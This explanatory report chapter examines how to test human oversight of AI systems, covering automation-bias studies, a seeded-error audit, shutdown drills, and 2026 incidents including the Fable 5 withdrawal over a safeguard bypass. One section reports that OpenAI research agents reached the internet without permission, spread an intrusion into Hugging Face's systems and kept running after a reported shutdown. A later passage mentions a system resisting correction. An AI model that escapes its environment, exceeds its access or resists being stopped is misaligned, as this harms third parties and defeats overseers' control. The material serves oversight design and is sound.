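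Those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. Half of the first group's cases came with sound advice, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores on the other half by more than this average. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making the advice optional gave little protection.

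Neither experiment shows how the doctors would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below their baseline. A hospital that relies on a clinician to catch the system's errors may therefore be relying on someone the system has made less accurate. To check for this effect, a test should include some cases in which the overseer sees no AI output.

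### Staff who can override a score

A radiologist can compare an AI's suggestion with the image, but discrimination is harder to see because each individual score may look reasonable. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias.

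In its account of the study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The decisions were experimental, and staff might take more care with real applicants. But they would still have no obvious way to tell from a single recommendation which of the two systems had made it.

The result also shows why a company should not measure oversight by counting overrides. If staff reject one score in ten whether the model is sound or biased, they are not filtering out its errors. A better test is to show overseers, days apart, two applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality, repeat this with many pairs, and compare the decisions. Someone should also check for patterns across thousands of decisions, because no individual overseer sees that many.

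Small obstacles discourage people from correcting errors they could have found. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A bank creates the same obstacle if it requires a written justification for every override but none for accepting a score.

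Human oversight does sometimes work. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that child welfare experts corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The child welfare experts may have done better because they knew things about a family that were not in the algorithm's data and could check the advice against them.

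### Drivers who have to take back control

A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated system. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites an analysis of 520 cases from earlier research in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. That is well under the ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows, but the averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers can be much slower than their study's average. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite earlier work in which drivers who faced no urgent danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. L3Pilot (2020), a European research project on automated driving, presented a large meta-analysis of such studies and pointed out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover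 times, so a manufacturer that reports only the average leaves out the drivers who are most likely to crash.

Taking the wheel in time does not guarantee a safe outcome. In a simulator experiment reported in *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), participants read from a side screen for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were coming up in the other lane, so the driver had to move between them, let both pass or brake to a stop. The scenario came from an earlier study in which 59% of participants hit another vehicle.

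Schnebelen and colleagues analysed 113 drivers to find which characteristics predicted a takeover without a collision. The most important were spatial working memory, skill at tracking a moving target by hand, and annual mileage. Their best model predicted the outcome correctly for about 71% of drivers, which is too inaccurate for an employer to use such tests to decide who can be an overseer.

Wang and Zhou's own data come from real roads, where 364 drivers used systems that steer and control speed but require constant supervision. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time left before a collision, at the current speeds, fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

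Drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, so the takeovers may not have caused the danger. Taking control does not immediately remove the hazard, so a test should keep timing until the car is at a safe distance or, for the pumps, until they have stopped.

### Pilots who continue an unstable landing

Airline pilots have long training, clear criteria and an explicit instruction to intervene. If an approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, airline rules typically require a *go-around*, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable and only around 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would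 go around in about 12 of those and continue the landing in the other 388.

The figure does not separate crews who failed to notice the problem from crews who noticed and carried on. Inattention alone probably does not explain such a low rate among trained professionals who are watching their instruments. Most of the 388 landings end without an accident, so crews may conclude that the rule is too cautious. An overseer of an AI system could reach the same conclusion about alarms after ignoring some without consequences.

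Some accidents would still happen even if crews always followed the rule. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports on a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway. A go-around might have prevented 83% of them, but in just over half, the approach was fully stable and the instability began only during the landing. Crews therefore have to stay ready to intervene after the approach has passed its check.

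Many overseers of AI systems may lack the clear authority that pilots have to abort a landing. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists as a mistaken assumption the belief that human operators have the authority to decide. An assessor can test for this authority at a hospital by asking a night-shift nurse to suspend the warning system without phoning anyone. It would also help to know how managers treated the last person who stopped the system unnecessarily.

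### What checklists and empirical tests can show

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained, know about their tendency to trust the system too much, and have a stop button. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether the overseers detect problems, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

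A checklist can quickly reveal, without an experiment, that something essential is missing, such as a stop button. But passing every item does not show that overseers would intervene when needed. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, would have passed an item on training, and probably one on awareness of automation bias.

The wording of the items affects how an assessor can verify them. Among their questions for recruitment software, Punzi and colleagues ask whether overseers know the risks that automation bias poses to applicants, and whether they can correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases. An assessor can verify that these corrections and adjustments are possible by trying to make them.

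Langer and colleagues also point out that an auditor could always add requirements to a checklist, such as a maximum length for an overseer's shift, and that nobody has settled how often to go through it. Without firm standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

An empirical test provides direct evidence of performance and can compare two screen designs or two training courses. It also costs much more, because the company needs people who know how to run experiments with human participants. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, and it is unclear how soon a software update or a change of staff makes it out of date. Fairness is particularly hard to test because several definitions of it conflict, so researchers cannot always say which outputs an overseer should have rejected.

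Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test only if the result isn't clear enough. That would save money, but a clear result can also be misleading, as Knight Capital's reviews of its own controls showed. It would be better to decide whether to test based on how severe the possible harm is. A checklist may be enough for software that suggests meeting times, but the people overseeing an intensive-care warning system need to be tested even if the system meets every item on the checklist.

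### A test with 40 planted errors

A bank can test the people who oversee its loan-scoring model by planting seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs, among ordinary cases. One way to do it is this:

1. Two experienced loan officers choose 40 wrong scores on which they agree. They take them from past mistakes and plausible faults, and include subtle errors as well as obvious ones.
2. The bank mixes these with 360 correct scores, using closed files or invented applicants so that no customer receives a wrong decision.
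3. Several overseers work through the cases at their normal pace, on their normal shifts. They know that the bank runs such tests, but not when or with which cases.
4. The software records which documents they open, what they decide and when.
5. The bank sets the pass marks before anyone sees a result.

In this invented example, the overseers produce the following results:

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
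|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Correct scores | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| Total | 46 | 354 | 400 |

They caught 28 of the 40 errors, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 55% to 82% (using the Wilson method). If the bank must show a catch rate above 60% to pass, the overseers would have needed to catch at least 31. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 320 planted errors.

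The calculation assumes the 40 results are independent, which they may not be. If four overseers each saw ten errors and caught ten, nine, five and four, the total is still 28, but a customer's protection depends heavily on who is working that day. The bank should therefore look at each person's results as well as the total, preferably to help those who need it rather than to punish anyone.

*False overrides*, in which overseers reject a correct output, matter just as much. Someone who rejected 70% of all scores at random would also catch about 28 of the 40 errors, but would reject about 252 correct scores too. The overseers in the example rejected 18 correct scores, or 5% of them. If each false override turns a right decision into a wrong one, and each justified override does the reverse, oversight reduced the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 30.

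This modest gain depends on how often the model is wrong. The test used one error in ten cases so that the bank would not need thousands of cases. If only one live score in 100 is wrong, 400 applications contain four errors. At the same rates, the overseers would correct about three of them and wrongly override about 20 correct scores. Oversight would then be worthwhile only if correcting one error outweighs about seven wrong overrides. That may be true if a wrong override only sends the file to a colleague for a second look. Overseers may also be less alert when errors are rare, so they could catch a smaller share of errors in live use than in the test.

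The 12 errors that got through are the most useful part of the result, because the records show what went wrong:

| What the records show | Errors | Failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer never opened the document that contradicted the score | 5 | Did not notice | Show the document beside the score |
| The overseer opened it and accepted the score | 4 | Trusted the system | Ask for a judgement before showing the score |
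| The override came after the letter went out | 2 | Decided too late | Hold letters for longer |
| The overseer began an override and abandoned it when the screen asked for a manager's approval | 1 | Lacked authority or willingness | Remove the approval step |

Someone may open a document without reading it. A short interview after the test can show whether the four people in the second row saw the contradiction. Asking them during the test would put them on their guard.

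### How slow operators change the pump calculation

The time budget for the town's pumps allowed the operator 60 seconds to decide, which brought the pumps to rest 25 seconds before the main would burst. Trials with real operators might show that 60 seconds is typical but that the slowest 5% take 95 seconds or more. For those operators, the total is at least:

40 (detection) + 5 (alarm) + 95 (decision) + 5 (command) + 45 (slowdown) = 190 seconds

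The limit is 180 seconds, so if the operators were the only protection, the main would burst on at least one demand in 20. A shorter average time would not necessarily help, because the failures come from the slowest responses. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers, did find that groups with a longer average time also varied more, but the average alone is not enough to tell how often someone exceeds a limit.

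A small number of trials can easily miss the slow decisions. If 5% of decisions take too long, 20 trials have a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of decisions exceed the 85 seconds available takes 59 trials, all within that limit. The trials should cover different operators and hours of the day. L3Pilot lists participants' awareness that they are in an experiment as one limitation of driving studies. The same limitation applies here, because an operator who expects a test will probably react faster.

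An automatic halt, which skips the alarm and the decision, takes 40 + 5 + 45 = 90 seconds, half the time limit. However, nobody can prevent a needless stop after a false reading. For these pumps, a needless stop matters little because the reservoir holds hours of supply.

Under the pump specification, a separate device stops the pumps unless an operator confirms in time that the pressure is normal. The operator can still cancel a necessary stop. The trials should therefore include real faults as well as false alarms, and count a wrong cancellation as a failure even if the operator made it within five seconds.

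### Training, staffing and interfaces that help

Practice has the clearest benefit for drivers. The meta-analysis found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which drivers who practised regained control faster than those who had only read instructions or followed a tutorial. But practice did not improve where they looked, so it may have improved their physical response more than their understanding of the situation.

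General training about AI seems to help less. Flawed advice lowered the physicians' scores despite their 20-hour course, although the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers with cases in which the system is known to be wrong. This is sensible, and the bank can check whether it works by training half its overseers this way and using the seeded-error test to compare the two groups on new errors.

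Some changes to what overseers see have worked in trials. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

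Given the interval, the benefit could be large or slight, and because the trial tested both additions together, it is unclear which one helped. The ratings came from three other language models. If those models make the same mistake as the chatbot, the light may turn green for a wrong answer, and the physician would then have even less reason to doubt it. A seeded-error test of such a screen should include errors that the rating models also miss.

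Alerts that drivers could hear or feel produced faster takeovers than visual alerts alone. Explanations of the system's output are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

There is less direct evidence on staffing. The mammography experiment suggests putting experienced people on the cases where errors matter most. The driving studies found that a handheld device or a visual side task slows people down, so an employer should not give a pump operator paperwork while they watch for alarms. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.

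Adding a second overseer does not necessarily improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that overriding a system should not harm an overseer's career. A bank that measures its staff by files per hour would have to exclude the time they spend on overrides, because otherwise each error they catch would lower their measured output.

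### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green draws a more radical conclusion from evidence of this kind. Many policies let a government agency use an algorithm for sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the condition protects nobody while making the algorithm look acceptable and giving the agency a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

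Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, also warn that a poor design creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

One reply is to specify the human's role. If a rule states whether it requires an approver or a supervisor in Baum and Laux's sense, which errors that person must guard against, and how quickly they must act, an agency can no longer comply just by having someone present. This addresses the complaint that rules are vague, but not the evidence that people perform badly, because even a precisely described task may be impossible for people to do.

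Testing addresses that evidence directly, and Green himself wants agencies to support any proposed oversight with empirical evidence. He also wants them to justify using the algorithm at all, and to submit both justifications to public review before adopting it. A test of the overseers cannot replace the justification for using the algorithm. The bank's experiment can show that overseers catch 70% of the planted errors, but not whether it is right to score loan applicants this way.

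The remaining option is to automate the urgent intervention, as the automatic halt does for the pumps. People keep some control, as with the emergency braking in Baum and Laux's example, because they set the trigger in advance and can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. This works where an instrument can detect the fault. The bank cannot use this approach because no sensor can detect that an applicant deserved a loan.

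Green's argument is strongest against rules that rely on people to catch errors in individual decisions, the task that most of the experiments with clinicians and bank staff measured. It is weaker against a stop function for a system that is visibly failing, because the overseer does not have to outperform the model on a difficult case. Even then, the go-around figure is a reason to test people before depending on them to stop such a system.

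If overseers fail the test and changing the screen, training or staffing doesn't help, the bank has to plan as if the errors they miss will reach customers, and decide whether it would still use the model. Rewording the oversight policy will not protect anyone from those errors.

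## Rehearsing shutdowns and learning from real ones

Even if a hospital has tested its stop button and its nurses separately, it may be unable to shut down a faulty AI system at two in the morning because the doctor who must approve the shutdown is asleep and the supplier's helpline doesn't open until nine. Exercises reveal such gaps by taking everyone involved through a shutdown together. NIST's 2006 guide to exercises for computer systems, SP 800-84, distinguishes a *tabletop exercise*, in which people discuss what they would do, from a *functional exercise*, in which they carry out those actions in a simulated emergency.

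In June 2024, the US agency CISA held a discussion exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through a simulated security incident in an AI system. They mainly discussed how companies and agencies would work together, so the exercise offers little evidence of how fast anyone could halt a system. The exercises below are invented and focus on the halt.

### Talking through a shutdown

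A hospital uses a warning system that monitors 60 patients on ordinary wards overnight and alerts nurses when a patient is getting worse. The manufacturer runs the software on rented servers. Rehearsing a shutdown through discussion takes two hours and requires a night nurse, the doctor on call, the duty manager, a computer technician and someone from the manufacturer. A facilitator reveals the scenario in stages.

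| Time | What the facilitator reveals | What the group has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A nurse sees a low score beside a patient who is plainly getting worse | Whom does she tell? May she suspend the system herself? |
| 02:25 | Two more scores look too low, and the doctor on call does not answer | Who decides now, and after how long a wait? |
| 02:40 | The manufacturer's emergency number plays a recorded message | What can the hospital halt alone? Who can reach the server company? |
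| 03:00 | The scores are off on every ward | Who checks 60 patients, and how often? |
| 03:30 | The technician offers to restart the server to see if that helps | What must someone copy first? |
| 07:00 | The manufacturer reports a fix and asks to switch the system back on | Who decides, and on what evidence? |

The facilitator should ask for names, phone numbers and contract clauses. If a participant answers "My manager would know", the facilitator should record that as a finding, because the manager may be on holiday when a real shutdown is needed.

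Some fallback plans fail because they need more staff than are available. If the written plan is to check every patient hourly and each check takes five minutes, 60 patients need 300 minutes of nursing an hour, or five nurses who do nothing else. If only four are available, a full round takes 75 minutes. The hospital can call in more staff, check the healthier patients less often, or accept the longer interval, but it should choose before it needs the plan.

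Discussing a shutdown is inexpensive and cannot hurt a patient, but people only describe what they believe they would do, and everyone they need is already awake and in the room.

### Carrying out a live drill

In a live drill, staff make the calls and halt the system. The same hospital could run one like this:

1. The hospital tells ward staff that a drill will take place some time in the next three months. Only senior managers, the manufacturer and an observer know the night.
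2. A second team watches the real scores from another room and ends the drill with an agreed phrase if any patient is in danger.
3. The observer adds invented patients with wrong scores to the ward screens, and starts the clock when the first one appears.
4. Staff make the real phone calls and open each one with the word "exercise".
5. Someone with authority suspends the scores. The observer confirms this on every ward's own screen.
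6. Nurses complete a full round of checks by hand.
7. The technician copies the logs, settings and software version before anyone restarts anything.
8. The observer gives the duty manager a request to restart with one required test result missing. The manager should refuse it.
9. Everyone meets the next day. Each problem gets an owner and a date, and the hospital later repeats the steps that failed.

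The results might look like this:

| Event | Clock | Minutes since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong score appears | 02:10 | 0 |
| A nurse reports it | 02:31 | 21 |
| The duty manager decides to suspend the system | 03:02 | 52 |
| The scores disappear from every ward | 03:04 | 54 |
| Nurses finish the first manual round | 04:19 | 129 |
| An engineer at the manufacturer answers | 04:40 | 150 |

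The halt itself took two minutes, so a faster stop button would hardly help. Letting the nurse suspend the system without permission would have removed the scores 31 minutes sooner. The table also shows that some patients had neither a score nor a check for up to 75 minutes after the halt, a gap that a stop time budget can miss. Nurses could shorten that gap by starting the manual round as soon as someone doubts the scores.

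The observer should also record who did not answer, what each person believed at the time and which steps staff improvised. An improvised step often points to a gap in the written procedure. It is worth testing whether people can be reached even when nobody halts anything, as the EU trading rules require. Later drills should use other shifts, since the most experienced nurse doing well one night is weak evidence of how her colleagues would do.

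### How long the withdrawal of Fable 5 took

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was in effect an unannounced shutdown drill that affected real customers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on Thursday night about a way round the safeguards. Early on Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

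The models were still running when that deadline passed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., up to nine hours after the call and up to four hours and 39 minutes after the order. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, the chief executive of the software company Indusface says that access ended "inside ninety minutes", but that seems to have been the deadline rather than the time the shutdown took.

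Almost half of the nine hours had passed before Anthropic had a written order, so a drill for this kind of halt should start the clock at the first phone call and include the argument over whether the caller has the authority to give the order. It is not possible to work out from these times how fast Anthropic's technical stop was, because the accounts don't include when its staff issued the command.

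A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when it first heard of it. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The company and the government had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass must be to justify a pause.

### Why everyone lost access, and what happened to their work

The order to bar foreign nationals took effect immediately and also applied inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The halt left all other Claude models available, but it was not limited to the users the order covered.

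A list of trusted American organisations would not have solved this on the day, because those organisations also employ foreign nationals. The company could have found this limitation beforehand by asking whether it could separately cut off a single customer, country, type of request or nationality. For each group it cannot cut off separately, it needs to know how many other people a halt would affect.

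Customers who used Fable 5 interactively had a fallback. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report from am.ee, reports that Anthropic told developers new sessions would open on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software would fail, and Anthropic advised those companies to change models.

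Developers' automated work therefore stopped mid-task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it heavily. Shutting down a model that had been in use for a year would have interrupted far more work.

A customer can rehearse the same loss in an afternoon by blocking the model in a test copy of its software. Staff should look for half-finished tasks and check whether the software switches to another model automatically. They should also test the replacement model on their own cases, because one that answers promptly but misreads invoices could do more harm than an error message.

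### The terms on which the models returned

The restart took much longer than the halt and happened in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the first stage limited the risk by restricting who could use it.

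The technical condition was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The figure covers only that technique, so it is evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported fault but doesn't rule out other bypasses. The company also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

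If so, it is hard to tell which result persuaded the government. Axios reported that on 27 June the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had already judged it safe. Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models, rapid notice of serious bypasses and staff for joint research. These promises may make another dispute less likely, but they do not make the restarted model safer. Customers had no public criterion for predicting when the model would return.

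Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to propose a scale for rating the severity of a bypass. The criteria are how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find it. An exercise could test the scale by giving the same bypass report to a company team and a government team. If one team rates the bypass as minor and the other as severe, the scale will not prevent a repeat of the events of 12 June.

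### Stopping agents that belong to someone else

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed the system stopped but did not know who owned it. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff decide that the test may continue |
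| 5–6 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after a shared service fails, rebuilds the service and returns it to use |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| Weekend of 11 July | The intrusion spreads through Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an intrusion of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
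| 19 July | An alert reveals unexpected agent activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that all work with the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

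Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own servers, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting the company's security alerts helped reveal the pattern. Staff then closed the way in, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The disclosure gives no clock times, so readers cannot calculate from it how long detection or the halt took.

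The halt protected Hugging Face, but agents kept running at OpenAI, and on 19 July some gained extensive access to the company's own systems. The source of the intrusion stayed unknown for four days after the announcement and at least eight days after the weekend it happened. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and found matching credentials the same day. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

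Comparing technical traces earlier could have saved days. AI developers and the companies that host their tools could rehearse this by having a host send each developer a few traces and ask whether the activity is theirs. They should measure how long each developer takes to answer, including on a Sunday.

OpenAI removed one weakness when it repaired the shared service in early July, but agents were getting out again two days after the service came back. A closely watched test of agents in the rebuilt environment, before it returned to normal use, might have shown that they could still get out.

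The version that turned up on 29 July, six days after OpenAI's teams had reported the whole family shut down, shows how easily a halt can be incomplete. In a drill, someone who did not write the list of running copies should search for copies missing from it.

While responding to the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours. A hospital or bank that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test its chosen model on old incident records before the next incident.

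Both companies changed their procedures. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which matters because this intrusion spread over a weekend. OpenAI says it will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It lets models resume one use at a time, with conditions on network access and monitoring. These are the companies' descriptions of their plans, and only an exercise or another incident can show whether staff follow them.

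### What stopped 241 of 1,213 harmful systems

The summer's two events are unusual, so they are a poor basis for choosing most exercises. Perez's study of recorded AI harms gives a broader picture. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, with 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. He developed his questions on 80 incidents and applied them to the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of these because AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

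Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213, or about 80%. An apology, a later software update or a lawsuit did not count as a stop. The remaining 241 incidents had these endings:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision | 76 | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its racist posts |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars |
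| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | |
| A built-in technical mechanism | 32 | |

Built-in mechanisms account for only 13% of the stops, but a successful automatic stop is less likely to enter the database because it may prevent the harm that would have led someone to report it. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how often automatic stops work, though it is good evidence that institutions do much of the stopping once harm becomes public.

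It is also hard to say what counts as interrupting a harm. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal after a completed harm, so he does not count a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child. But he does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Suspending the tests arguably prevented further crashes, but docking the robots may also have prevented further collisions.

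In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing switch or legal power but did not. In the other 632, a way to stop was possible but did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. Perez recorded no case in which stopping was impossible even in principle. The two groupings below cover the same 632 incidents.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
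|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| System is not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acts as an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

American courts could easily have stopped using scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in bail and sentencing decisions, but no institution had the responsibility and authority to review and suspend it. A Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 lacked the necessary technology, because its cameras could not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky.

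The rows for agents and physical harms are of little use in assessing an agent that handles refunds. Perez's definition of an agent includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and of the 30 agents without a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Of the 51 physical harms in the technology column, 18 came from chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

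People stopped agents in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a decision and 18% for systems that are not agents. The difference remains after controlling for the type of harm. Perez leaves open whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because they are responding to greater danger. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer, and xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators tried to correct it.

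### How far to trust the incident figures

The two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately, and their agreement varied by question. Cohen's kappa in the table discounts agreement that would arise by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
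| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60% | 0.32 |

Kappa can look low when most cases share one answer, as they do for the second question. This explains less of the low kappa for the third question, where the answers were more evenly spread. The split between 340 cases where a stop went unused and 632 where none existed is therefore much less certain than the finding that most systems kept running. There is no measure of agreement for the division between authority and technology.

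Perez resolved disagreements between the models using rules he had registered beforehand, but he registered them after seeing the models disagree on a preview of 200 incidents. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the classification of five. If he had settled the contested cases the other way, the share of cases without a stop would have risen to about 86%.

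Perez's decision to class cases of deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority matters more than these disputes. He also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and a reader who considers that limit decisive would move many cases into the technology column. The database also contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later.

For planning exercises, the 340 unused stops are the most useful result, even if the true number is a hundred higher or lower. Drills that begin with an order to press the button cannot reproduce this failure, so the observer should present an ambiguous fault and wait to see whether anyone decides to stop the system.

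### Restarting the Boeing 737 MAX

Deciding when to restart can be as difficult as deciding to stop, and aviation offers a clear model. Flight-control software on the 737 MAX could repeatedly push the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the fleet only after the second, when several other countries had already done so.

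The agency was more careful about returning the aircraft to service. In August 2020 it published its proposed conditions and invited comments. It lifted the grounding on 18 November, 20 months after imposing it, but each aircraft still had to meet the conditions before carrying passengers. A hospital could set similar conditions for restarting its warning system.

| Condition for the 737 MAX | Equivalent for the warning system |
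|---|---|
| New software compares two sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly after one faulty reading | A corrected version gives the right scores for the patients it missed and for new cases like theirs |
| Mechanics separate certain wires and test the sensors on each aircraft | Technicians test the connection and the stop on each ward |
| Each aircraft makes a flight without passengers | The system runs for two weeks while nurses rely on manual checks, and staff compare the results |
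| Pilots train in a simulator | Nurses practise on cases that contain the old fault |
| The agency itself, not Boeing, certifies each newly built aircraft | A doctor who does not work for the manufacturer approves the restart |

The test flight and its equivalent are especially valuable because they expose problems in the installed system that a laboratory test of the new software would miss. Because the conditions were published, airlines also knew what to prepare for, unlike Anthropic's customers in June.

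Canada and the European Union carried out their own reviews rather than relying on the American decision. They allowed flights again in January 2021 and added some requirements. Similarly, an AI system used in several hospitals might be ready to return to one but not to another that has different patients or fewer night staff.

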